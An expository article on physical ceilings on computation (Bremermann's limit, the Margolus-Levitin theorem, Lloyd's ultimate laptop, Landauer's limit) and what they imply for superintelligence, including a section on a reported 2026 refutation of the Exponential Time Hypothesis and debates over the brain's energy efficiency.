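# Bremermann's limit and the physical ceilings on superintelligence

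## Bremermann's 1962 limit and what he used it to show

Bremermann's limit is a proposed maximum on the rate at which a given mass of matter can process information. It equals c²/h, the speed of light squared divided by Planck's constant, or about 1.36×10^50 bits per second per kilogram. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 1962. It usually appears with two other physical ceilings on computing: Landauer's limit of 1961, on the heat released by erasing a bit, and the "ultimate laptop", an imaginary computer that the physicist Seth Lloyd described in 2000. Writers on superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the best human minds, now cite these ceilings as evidence that matter can compute vastly more than a brain does. Bremermann used his limit for nearly the opposite purpose, to show that faster machines would not by themselves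 solve the hard problems of artificial intelligence.

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. An operation is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit. A FLOP, the usual unit for AI computing, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and it takes many elementary operations. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million. Bremermann counted bits in transit, which are neither operations nor FLOPs, so his figure cannot be compared directly with a chip's rated speed.

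### From energy to bits

In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), Bremermann started from the fact that a machine can act on information only if the information has some physical form. He borrowed John von Neumann's word "marker" for whatever carries the information, such as a hole in a paper tape or a magnetized spot. A marker with n distinguishable states carries at most log₂ n bits, so a marker with eight states carries at most three.

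Now suppose the markers are energy levels. If the machine has a total energy E for them and can tell two energies apart only when they differ by at least ΔE, it can distinguish about n = E/ΔE levels. The number of bits it can store depends on how it divides the energy among markers. If E is a thousand times ΔE, a single marker that ranges over all the levels carries about 10 bits. Two markers with half the energy each carry about 18 bits together. The best arrangement is a thousand markers, each with just enough energy to be recognizably on or off, which together carry a thousand bits. The maximum number of bits is therefore E/ΔE.

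Relativity caps E. A machine of mass m contains energy mc² and no more. For ΔE Bremermann turned to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, in the form ΔE·Δt ≥ h, where h is Planck's constant. He took this to mean that a measurement lasting a time Δt cannot fix an energy more finely than h/Δt, a reading that physicists have since corrected. Dividing the available energy by the smallest distinguishable step gives the number of bits the machine can read in the time Δt:

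mc² ÷ (h/Δt) = (mc²/h) × Δt

The rate is therefore mc²/h bits per second, or c²/h per unit of mass.

The 1962 paper gives a limit of 2×10^47 bits per second per gram, higher than the modern figure of 1.36×10^47 (1.36×10^50 per kilogram) because Bremermann rounded up twice. He first rounded c² from 9×10^20 to 10^21, in centimetre-gram-second units. Dividing by h, about 6.6×10^-27, gave 1.5×10^47, which he rounded to 2×10^47. The rounding did no harm because he wanted an upper bound.

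The argument's weak point is its assumption that energy levels can stand in for every kind of marker. Bremermann argued that a receiver must measure a signal to use it, and that "it seems" any such measurement amounts to measuring an energy, since frequency and energy are proportional. Polarization or spin would only add parallel channels, which would have to share the same total energy. He also checked his result against Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, which is the bandwidth times log₂(1 + S/N), where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. With mc²/h as the bandwidth and a ratio of one, the formula gives the same rate. A higher ratio would give a higher rate, though, so the agreement depends on the choice of ratio, and Bremermann could say only that the noise must be of quantum-mechanical origin.

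### What counts as processing

Bremermann defined processing n bits as sending them over one or more channels inside the machine, for example between the memory and the arithmetic unit. He treated the arithmetic unit itself as a channel from its input to its output. A bit counts every time it travels through a channel. The machine's mass includes its power supply, so a computer that runs off the mains is only part of the system. Under these definitions, the bound applies to both serial and parallel machines, and to living things as well as artificial ones.

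Bremermann thought the figure was generous. A real machine would have to use some of its mass for the apparatus that reads the markers, and it would need redundancy to correct the errors that sometimes occur when reading at the limit of precision. Colleagues complained that the bound was too loose to be useful for any particular design. Bremermann agreed that sharper estimates would be welcome, but he valued this one because it held however a machine was built. He called it a conjecture and conceded that his argument did not "penetrate all the ramifications of the problem".

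Bremermann described the conjecture to W. W. Bledsoe in November 1960, and Bledsoe derived a consequence from it. Signals inside a computer travel no faster than light, and if ordinary matter is no denser than about 20 grams per cubic centimetre, the conjecture limits how many bits per second can flow in a given volume. From these two limits, Bledsoe found that no computer could fetch an item from memory in less than about 10^-20 seconds. This limits a machine that takes one step at a time, but a parallel machine can still do many things in each interval.

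### A computer the size of the Earth

Although 2×10^47 bits per second per gram is a very high rate, Bremermann called it small compared with the size of certain searches. He cited Marvin Minsky's estimate of 10^120 possible sequences of moves in chess. A mosaic of 100 by 100 cells, each black or white, is coarser than a television picture of the time, yet it has 2^10,000 possible patterns, or about 10^3000. Attempts to prove theorems by machine ran into trees of possibilities that grew in the same way.

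Bremermann imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth, just under 6×10^27 grams, running for the age of the Earth, which he put at no more than 10^10 years. Multiplying mass, time and rate gives roughly 10^93 bits. Later writers call a problem that requires processing more bits than this "transcomputational", a word they credit to him.

The total matters less than how little it buys. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, so n variables have 2^n of them, and 2^309 is about 10^93. If checking a combination costs a single bit, the Earth-sized computer gets through every combination of about 309 variables and then its time is up. A million such computers would manage about 20 variables more, because 2^20 is about a million. For the same reason errors in the inputs hardly count: the unrounded c²/h and the modern age of the Earth, 4.5 billion years, bring the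 total down to about 10^92, at a cost of three variables. (Bremermann's own example of an impossible search had 300 variables. By his figures the Earth-sized machine would in fact finish it, in some 20 million years.)

Bremermann concluded that more processing alone would never solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities, and that "we must look for quality, for refinements, for tricks". Faster computers would help, he wrote, but for problems in principle, "present day computers are about as fast as they ever will ...". He meant this as a statement about exponentials, and it holds because a trillionfold gain in speed adds only 40 variables to an exhaustive search. As a forecast about hardware, it would be badly wrong.

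### When counting possibilities misleads

The argument tacitly assumes that solving the problem means going through the possibilities one at a time. This is true of some problems, such as guessing the secret key of a well-designed cipher. There is no known way to tell a nearly right key from a hopeless one, so an attacker must try them all. An Earth-sized computer at Bremermann's limit, testing one key per bit processed, would get through every 256-bit key in about two minutes, but would need around 10^72 years for 512-bit keys. Cryptographers can rely on these estimates because they have worked to remove any structure that a search could exploit.

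A problem can have more possible inputs than the Earth-sized machine could list and still be easy to solve. Adding two 155-digit binary numbers has 2^310 possible inputs, yet a child with a pencil can do it in 155 columns. Accounts of transcomputational problems often include the human retina, on the grounds that a million light-sensitive cells with two states each could be in some 10^300,000 configurations. That figure counts the images an eye might receive and has no bearing on how much work it takes to see one of them.

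Bremermann knew this, and most of his paper is about evolution, which succeeds despite the number of possibilities. A species that has 10,000 genes with two variants each faces the same 10^3000 possibilities as the mosaic, and evolution can have tried only a tiny fraction of them. It proceeds by small improvements until it reaches what he called a point of stagnation. Suppose fitness depends on two genes and is ½ when both are off, 0 when only one is on, and 1 when both are on. An organism with both off is stuck, since either single change makes it worse. With many genes, the number of simultaneous changes that might be necessary again grows exponentially. He suspected that sexual reproduction exists partly to escape such traps, and tested the idea by "mating" trial solutions on a computer. The results were unspectacular on systems of linear equations. On linear programming, which here meant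 minimizing a quantity under several constraints, the method did well with four variables or fewer but broke down at eight. He expected the field to need a theory of heuristics, by which he meant any rules that eliminate unpromising possibilities.

Better methods have since brought the progress he hoped for on his examples. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s while examining a tiny fraction of the 10^120 sequences. In the *Computational Complexity* blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalled that in 2022 he had thought AI systems were far from being able to fill in the details of his informal proofs. Less than five years later, AI models were finding the proofs themselves. These systems also depend heavily on raw computing power, since training them takes enormous amounts of it. Bremermann contrasted speed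 with ingenuity and did not foresee methods that use speed to make better guesses about where to search.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem theorists have studied most closely to learn how far structure can speed up a search. Given a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, each involving at most three of them ("A is true, or B is false, or C is true"), the task is to find out whether some assignment of values meets every condition. Exhaustive search takes 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer whose running time grows as 1.618^n. With a limit of 10^93 steps, and ignoring a factor for the length of the list, this raises the largest number of variables the search is guaranteed to handle from 309 to about 445, though the running time still grows exponentially.

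In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst inputs with n variables. If the hypothesis is true, Bremermann's arithmetic applies in a milder form even to this highly structured problem, because each doubling of speed raises the ceiling on n by only a fixed number of variables, whatever the algorithm.

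The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic followed with its own proof. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). People have been simplifying the argument ever since. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports an 18-page self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

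Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a modest factor for the size of the input, it is 2 raised to an unknown constant times n × (log log n)/√(log n), where n is the number of variables. The fraction after n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With the unknown constant set to one and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still 0.97n at a million variables and 0.66n at 2^100.

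*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains why the algorithm is slow. The algorithm turns a 3-SAT problem into one huge sum over a network, where each node holds a table of values and each pair of nodes shares a string of bits. It rewrites the tests of whether two nodes agree on their shared string as a combination of terms that take less computation, merges groups of nodes, and repeats. Each further round cuts the exponent by a constant factor but squares the number of nodes needed.

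The algorithm has no practical use. Majdoddin estimates that it overtakes the best earlier ones for general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6×10^9) variables, and calculates that no algorithm built on the same grid of merges could gain anything below roughly 2^6000. Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could not read a problem that large, because it handles only 2^309 bits in its whole existence. OpenAI's version is also impractical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the paper's parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in the memory of any computer.

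Working programs for satisfiability use a different technique, conflict-driven clause learning, which records the cause of each dead end so the program can avoid repeating it. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this older technique. Clause learning has no comparable worst-case guarantee, but Fortnow observes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people now rarely meet a problem they cannot solve unless they go looking for hard ones. That experience matters more to Bremermann's question than the theorem does.

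Even in theory, the theorem's reach is limited. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) includes a survey of which neighbouring problems inherit a faster algorithm, and lists Independent Set, the search for a large group of points in a network with no direct links among them, as one that does. Several problems whose solutions must form a connected piece are not known to, because translating them into 3-SAT multiplies the number of variables and cancels the gain. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that the same obstacle leaves the travelling salesman problem at roughly 2^n steps.

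The result also doesn't settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input's length, and the new running time grows much faster. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose falling back on a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It rules out running times whose exponent is as low as the input's length to the power 0.99, or any other power below one, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. Brunner and colleagues show that many hardness results derived from the refuted hypothesis still hold under the weaker one, with slightly smaller exponents.

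The new algorithms don't speed up unstructured searches, because they work by analyzing the list of conditions a solution must meet. In an unstructured search, the searcher has no such list and can only try a candidate and learn whether it works. An ordinary computer then has to try essentially all 2^n candidates in the worst case. A quantum computer running Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm needs only about the square root of that number of steps, which would raise Bremermann's figure of 309 variables to about 618.

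## What quantum physics now says about the fastest possible computer

Bremermann's figure has held up better than his derivation of it. He took the energy–time uncertainty relation to mean that a short measurement can determine energy only imprecisely. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm showed in 1961 that no such limit exists, using a model that *The Time-Energy Uncertainty Relation* works through in detail. In their model, a particle moves freely along a line, so its energy depends only on its momentum. A second particle, the probe, interacts with it briefly and receives a kick proportional to that momentum. A shorter interaction weakens the kick, but a stronger coupling compensates. With strong enough coupling, the probe can measure the energy to any desired accuracy in an arbitrarily short time.

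The mistake was natural, because many real measurements do obey the relation. *Measuring Energy, Estimating Hamiltonians, and the Time-Energy Uncertainty Relation* gives the example of an excited atom that emits a photon. The photon's energy reveals the atom's energy, and the faster the atom decays, the less sharply defined that energy is. A better-designed measurement could in principle avoid this trade-off.

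Energy limits how fast a quantum system can change. Two quantum states are distinguishable, or orthogonal, if some measurement can always tell them apart. A system can be in a superposition of several energies, each with its own probability, so its energy has an average and a spread. As Deffner and Campbell recount in *Quantum speed limits* (2017), Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm proved in 1945 that a system with an energy spread of ΔE needs at least h/(4ΔE) to reach a state distinguishable from its present one. This does not cap the speed of computers, because a tiny probability of a huge energy can make the spread enormous even when the average is modest.

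### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, closed this gap in 1998. If E is a system's average energy above its ground state (the lowest energy it can have), the time t it needs to reach a distinguishable state satisfies

t ≥ h/4E

The proof is short. Let pₙ be the probability of the energy level Eₙ. Each level contributes to the state something like a clock hand of length pₙ, which turns through an angle of 2πEₙt/h in time t. All the hands start out pointing the same way. The state at time t is fully distinguishable from the original only when the hands cancel, which requires both the sum of pₙ cos(2πEₙt/h) and the sum of pₙ sin(2πEₙt/h) to be zero. For any x of zero or more,

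cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Putting each hand's angle in for x and averaging over the levels gives

cosine sum ≥ 1 − 4Et/h − (2/π)(sine sum)

If both sums are zero, then 4Et/h must be at least 1, which is the theorem.

A system with equal chances of having energy 0 and energy 2E reaches the limit exactly. After a time h/4E, the relative phase of its two energy components has shifted by half a turn, which puts the system in a new, fully distinguishable state. After another h/4E it returns to its original state, so it only alternates between the two. Margolus and Levitin showed that a long sequence of new states takes at least twice as long per step, so the maximum rate is 2E/h. Each joule added to a computer therefore allows at most about 3×10^33 more such steps per second.

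### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd considers an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that uses all its mass-energy for computation. Applying the Margolus–Levitin theorem to its energy of mc², about 9×10^16 joules, gives a limit of 4mc²/h, or 5.4×10^50 operations per second. This is exactly four times Bremermann's figure. At the slower rate for long sequences, it would be twice his figure.

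The agreement is not very surprising, because Planck's constant is an energy multiplied by a time, so any rate built only from it and an energy E must be E/h times a dimensionless number. Bremermann's misreading could change only that number and what the rate counts. His rate counted bits in transit, while Lloyd's counts changes of state. Lloyd also objects that the 1962 argument can miss some distinguishable states by counting energy levels, since several such states can share the same energy.

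Splitting the work among parallel parts does not change the total speed. If N gates (the devices that carry out single operations) share the energy equally, each has E/N and runs at 4E/(Nh) operations per second, so together they still manage 4E/h. A designer can choose between a few fast gates and many slow ones, though gravity may rule out putting all the energy into one gate. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) argues that no serial processor can exceed about 10^43 bits per second, whatever its mass. The ultimate laptop stays within this limit because it spreads its operations over a vast number of bits.

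A computer's energy sets its maximum speed, and its entropy sets its memory. The number of bits a system can hold is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states available to it, which is its maximum entropy expressed in bits. Lloyd estimated this for the laptop by treating it as a litre of radiation with a total energy of mc², which gives about 2×10^31 bits. Volume does not affect the maximum speed, but a litre holds twice as many bits as a sixteenth of a litre with the same energy. If the laptop used all its memory, each bit would flip around 10^19 times a second, or about 10^10 times before a signal travelling at the speed of light could cross the machine, so its parts would have to work in parallel.

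The general ceiling on memory is the Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. It limits a system's entropy to a fixed multiple of its energy times its radius. For a kilogram of matter in a litre, the bound is about 10^42 bits, far above Lloyd's estimate. A kilogram crushed into a black hole would reach the bound and compute as fast as the laptop, but its radius would be about 10^-27 metres, so it would hold only 4×10^16 bits. The black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, and Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, doubt that anyone could program it, because it could not shed the entropy its errors produced.

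Memory figures therefore mean little unless the computer's size is given. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts the ultimate laptop's memory at up to 10^17 bits per kilogram, which is close to the value for a black hole and 14 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's estimate for a one-litre computer.

### Heat, errors and ordinary matter

Nobody could use the laptop's speed as a design target, because using all its mass-energy would mean turning the machine into radiation at about 6×10^8 kelvin, some forty times hotter than the centre of the Sun. Lloyd compares this state to a thermonuclear explosion, and his calculation assumes complete control over every part of it.

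The computer would also make errors, and correcting one means erasing a bit, which produces heat. Even at 6×10^8 kelvin, its surface can radiate away only a limited number of bits per second, so Lloyd found that the machine would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10^10 operations. At that error rate it would still need a power flow of about 4×10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun, and would use energy equivalent to its own mass in less than a nanosecond. The two figures assume different surface areas: 0.01 square metres for the error rate, and the 0.06 square metres of a one-litre cube for the power. The difference is too small to make the design workable. Lloyd concluded that any such computer would have to run well below the maximum speed.

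His estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains around 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stores one bit, and the electrical and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons switch it, the bit can flip about 10^15 times a second. That makes 10^40 operations per second, nearly eleven orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop.

This too is an upper estimate, and it leaves out two serious problems, moving data in and out and getting rid of heat. At 10^12 bits per second, reading 10^23 bits in sequence would take thousands of years. If one in 10^10 operations produced an error, the one-kilogram computer would have to erase 10^30 bits every second, which at room temperature would release at least about three gigawatts of heat.

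Existing quantum computers already run close to the theorem's limit for the small amounts of energy they use. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) used the speed of an IBM processor's gates to infer how much energy they must involve. The inferred energies were of the same order as those that typically drive such hardware, which suggests that the gates could not run much faster without more energy. For gates acting on three qubits (quantum bits), the minimum was around 10^-28 joules, about 19 orders of magnitude less than the mass-energy of one carbon atom. A machine like this could go much faster only by putting more energy into its gates, and nearly all the energy in matter is in the mass of its particles.

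### Jordan's counterexample

All these estimates assume that each operation moves the computer to a distinguishable state. This is true of a conventional computer, where a measurement can detect whether a stored bit has flipped. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that an operation on a quantum computer need not produce a distinguishable state.

To run a computation of G gates, Jordan adds a clock, a row of qubits containing a single 1 whose position records how many gates have acted. The forces between the qubits make the 1 hop along the row, and each hop forward applies the next gate to the data. Jordan starts the 1 as a wave packet, a superposition of about G neighbouring positions. If the 1 instead moved from one definite position to the next, the machine would pass through G distinguishable states. Gates that do nothing pad the row at both ends,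 so the packet can begin before the first real gate and finish after the last.

A packet this wide overlaps heavily with where it was a moment earlier. It passes through only about three distinguishable states over the whole run, no matter how large G is.

A wide packet also needs little energy. In the basic version, both the average energy and its spread shrink in proportion to 1/G², while the run takes a time proportional to G². The machine obeys the Margolus–Levitin theorem, since the whole run lasts about as long as the minimum time to flip one bit with that much energy. But G gates act in that time, so the number of gates per second for each unit of energy grows without limit as G grows. The time at which any one gate acts is very uncertain, but the gates still act in the right order because their timings are correlated. In Jordan's worked example, the final measurement finds the completed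 result at least 88% of the time.

As G rises, the machine's energy falls faster than its speed, so it becomes more efficient but not faster. A second version keeps the speed constant while the energy spread shrinks. Getting ever higher speeds from a fixed energy would require ever stronger forces between the qubits. Jordan leaves open whether another design could avoid this, and whether such a computer could tolerate noise. The energy here is measured above the ground state, so it excludes the mass of the hardware. The simplest clock needs a qubit for every gate, so longer computations need heavier machines. Jordan's result shows that the theorem does not imply a speed limit, but it does not describe a kilogram of matter that computes faster than the ultimate laptop.

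Jordan concluded that energy alone does not cap computing speed. A cap requires further assumptions, such as limits on how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals can travel. A gate that acts on two neighbouring qubits cannot finish before a signal has crossed between them. Atoms in a solid are about 2×10^-10 metres apart, a distance light covers in a little under 10^-18 seconds. A kilogram with 10^25 atoms could therefore perform roughly 10^43 such gates per second, which is a thousand times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter and seven orders of magnitude below Bremermann's limit.

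### Replies, and what remains of the limit

In *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, Sinitsyn (2017) objected that Jordan's construction imitates a circuit and is not a complete algorithm, so the comparison with ordinary computing may be unfair. He also thought it unclear whether the scheme allows error correction without using much energy. But he accepted the underlying point and gave his own example. A single qubit receives a long string of 0s and 1s and rotates by 1/n of a full flip for each 1. A final measurement then rules out one of two possible remainders when the number of 1s is divided by 2n. A conventional machine has to flip at least one stored bit for every 1 that arrives. The qubit's rotations are n times smaller, so it can make them n times faster with the same strength of control. The problem is artificial, but it is a complete computation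 whose intermediate states are not distinguishable.

Researchers who model black holes as computers have encountered the same assumption. *Complexity Is Simple!* (Cottrell and Montero, 2017) showed that if a large black hole behaves like a circuit that applies one gate at a time, each gate must change the black hole's state only slightly, and Lloyd's bound does not cover such gates. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2021) adds that in some theoretical models the complexity of a black hole's state grows faster than a limit based on Lloyd's bound allows.

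A computer that does step through distinguishable states still has a speed limit, though the limit is hard to reach. Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, proved that over a run of fixed length, such a machine's gate rate can grow at most in proportion to its power. If the part that controls the gates behaves classically, the rate grows only as the square root of power, so a hundred times the power gives ten times the speed. Woods also showed that quantum control can, in principle, come arbitrarily close to proportional growth. *A Square-Root Barrier to Quantum Gate Speed under Linear Coupling* (2026) shows that one simple kind of interaction between control and data brings back the square-root limit.

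Reilly and Lloyd still use the theorem to count operations. They define the physical counterpart of computing time as 4Et/h, the most bit flips that energy E allows in time t, and treat it as the maximum number of logical operations of any kind. They do not cite Jordan. Their formula holds for bit flips, but applying it to every logical operation requires the assumption that Jordan's construction does not need.

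Bremermann's limit therefore still holds, within a factor of four, as a limit on how often a kilogram of matter can change from one distinguishable state to another. It applies to every conventional computer, because these machines store their intermediate results as readable bits. For quantum computers in general, the spacing of qubits and the speed of light set firmer limits.

Bremermann's argument about exhaustive search still holds, because a fourfold higher rate adds only two variables to the 309 that the Earth-sized computer could handle. A computer with the Earth's mass, made of ordinary atoms and performing 10^43 operations per second per kilogram, would handle only about 280 variables in the time the Earth has existed.

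## Landauer's limit and how close brains and chips are to it

Landauer's limit caps how many bits a computer can erase per joule of heat it releases. For brains and present-day chips, it is by far a tighter constraint than Bremermann's limit or the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which cap how fast matter can compute. A 1.5-kilogram brain at Bremermann's limit would process about 2×10^50 bits per second, but the energy a brain uses is enough for fewer than 10^22 erasures per second.

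### The cost of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit at absolute temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the minimum is about 3×10^-21 joules, or 0.018 electronvolts (eV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt.

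Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was, so two possible states of the memory become one. But the laws governing individual particles never turn two different starting states into the same final state. The difference between the two memory states must therefore pass into the surroundings, for example into the motion of nearby molecules, so the surroundings now have twice as many possible arrangements. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, so doubling the number adds k ln 2. Adding this much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes kT ln 2 of heat.

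Antoine Bérut and colleagues first measured this heat in 2012. Their memory was a microscopic bead that could sit in either of two neighbouring traps, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, nudged the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. The more slowly they did this, the closer the average heat came to kT ln 2. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues reset magnetic memory bits using 4.2×10^-21 joules each, 44% above the minimum. In 2020 Karel Proesmans and colleagues showed that the extra energy needed to erase a bit in a limited time is inversely proportional to the time allowed. Most physicists accept the principle, though some philosophers of physics, including John Norton, consider the usual derivations circular.

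Landauer's limit allows at most 3.5×10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature, regardless of the computer's mass or speed. A computer can reuse the energy in the Margolus–Levitin theorem for its next operation, but it has to release the heat from erasing bits. A colder computer can erase each bit with less energy, but on a warm planet, refrigerating it takes at least as much energy as the computer saves.

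The physical limits on a computer's speed and on the heat it must give off can be very far apart. Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform up to 10^40 operations per second. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off at least about 3×10^19 watts of heat, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### Computing without erasing

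Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Adding 5 and 3 and keeping only the 8 loses information, because 8 could have come from other pairs. If the computer also keeps the 5, it can recover the 3 by subtraction, so it has erased nothing. Yves Lecerf in the 1960s and Charles Bennett in 1973 independently showed that any computation can proceed entirely by such reversible steps. The leftover numbers would soon fill the memory, so Bennett's computer copies out its answer and then runs backwards, which returns the working memory to its blank starting state without erasing information. According to Reilly and Lloyd, this increases the memory needed by a constant factor.

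The hardware also has to avoid wasting energy, which is harder. A conventional chip charges a wire straight from the power supply and later drains it to ground, and loses energy as heat both times. A reversible circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually and returns most of the charge to the supply. It loses less energy when the voltage changes more slowly, so the chip has to run slowly to save energy. Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible chips since the 1990s, regards this trade-off between speed and energy as the field's biggest challenge, according to Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

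Errors bring back some of the heat that Landauer's limit requires. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that if each step has a small probability ε of going wrong, it adds roughly ε log₂(1/ε) bits of disorder, which the computer must either store or erase. At one error in a million steps, about 50,000 steps would produce as much heat as erasing one bit. That is far less than erasing a bit at every step, but the total still grows with the length of the computation.

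In 2025 the London company Vaire Computing reported results from a reversible test chip called Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes an on-chip power supply that recycles the energy. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a data frequency of 500 megahertz and energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, where anything above 1 is a net gain. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* reports a power saving of around 30%, which fits the adder's figure if the factor compares a conventional circuit's energy use with Ice River's. Vaire's Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe, for *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, that the team had kept the logic simple and unoptimized to concentrate on the resonator, which stores and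 returns energy. The chip is a proof of concept, and a 30% saving closes very little of the gap of several orders of magnitude between present chips and Landauer's limit.

### What 20 watts can pay for

The human brain uses between 10 and 20 watts. Erasing a bit at body temperature (310 kelvin) takes at least 3×10^-21 joules, so a brain using 20 watts could erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second.

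Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what a brain does. His main method counts the signals that arrive at synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which together receive roughly 10^13 to 10^15 nerve impulses ("spikes") per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike received gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at under 10%.

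He gave less weight to estimates that scale up from one part of the brain, because it is uncertain how much computation that part's work requires and how closely the rest of the brain resembles it. These estimates also vary widely. Hans Moravec's 1988 figure for the retina, based on his experience with robot vision, implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output signals imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second, though those networks may be far larger than necessary.

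The Landauer upper bound of 7×10^21 is well above most of these numbers. It would be a good estimate only if the brain erased bits with the minimum energy and each FLOP needed only one erasure, and neither is likely. A FLOP on two 8-bit numbers that keeps only an 8-bit result loses at least 8 bits, which lowers the maximum to about 10^21 FLOPs per second. An efficient present-day multiplier circuit erases 512 bits for the same operation, which lowers it to about 10^19.

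The brain also uses far more energy than the minimum. Breaking down one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, releases about 25 kT, and a single spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, points out that a neuron uses all its complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, or output fibre. He expects estimates based on Landauer's limit to substantially overstate how much the brain computes.

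Carlsmith doesn't consider the bound certain either. Landauer's limit restricts erasures, and a computation can need many FLOP while erasing almost nothing. Splitting a number into its two prime factors is an example, since multiplying the factors gives the number back. To get from erasures to FLOP, Carlsmith must also assume that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, or gives off as much heat as erasing one would, and that one FLOP can reproduce what matters about that operation. The evidence for the first assumption is mostly that the brain is warm, noisy and wasteful, the opposite of what reversible computing requires. Paul Christiano, one of the experts he consulted, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to match one FLOP. On the brain's energy budget that gives less than 2×10^19 FLOP per second, a tighter upper bound than Landauer's that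 depends more on biology than on thermodynamics.

### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, the energy it uses for each FLOP could erase about seven million bits at Landauer's limit. Writers on AI risk have argued at length about whether a better design could avoid using that much energy.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued against attempts to predict the arrival of human-level AI from the brain's computing power. He held that a machine could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses, partly because biology is inefficient. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of fibre before they can fire again. He concluded that the brain is roughly half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows at its temperature.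 The commonly quoted "six orders of magnitude" is a rounding from Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023).

Jacob Cannell had already reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, put the brain within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. If that is right, a machine that matches the brain on similar power will have used up most of the possible improvement in hardware, and will have little room to race ahead by redesigning its chips. He gave three reasons why a real computer must spend much more than kT ln 2:

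- **Reliability.** A bit stored with only 0.02 eV flips at random almost half the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate is about 1%, and dependable switching takes about 1 eV.
- **Analog synapses.** A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength, and Cannell assumed it does so to about 8-bit precision. An analog device gets its precision from averaging over many noisy particles, and each extra bit takes about four times as many. Eight bits take about 100,000 particles and roughly 6,000 eV. For all the brain's synapses this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
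- **Wiring.** A signal in an ordinary wire or nerve fibre loses energy along the whole way. Charging 0.1 to 1 eV for each bit and each nanometre, Cannell got another 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain.

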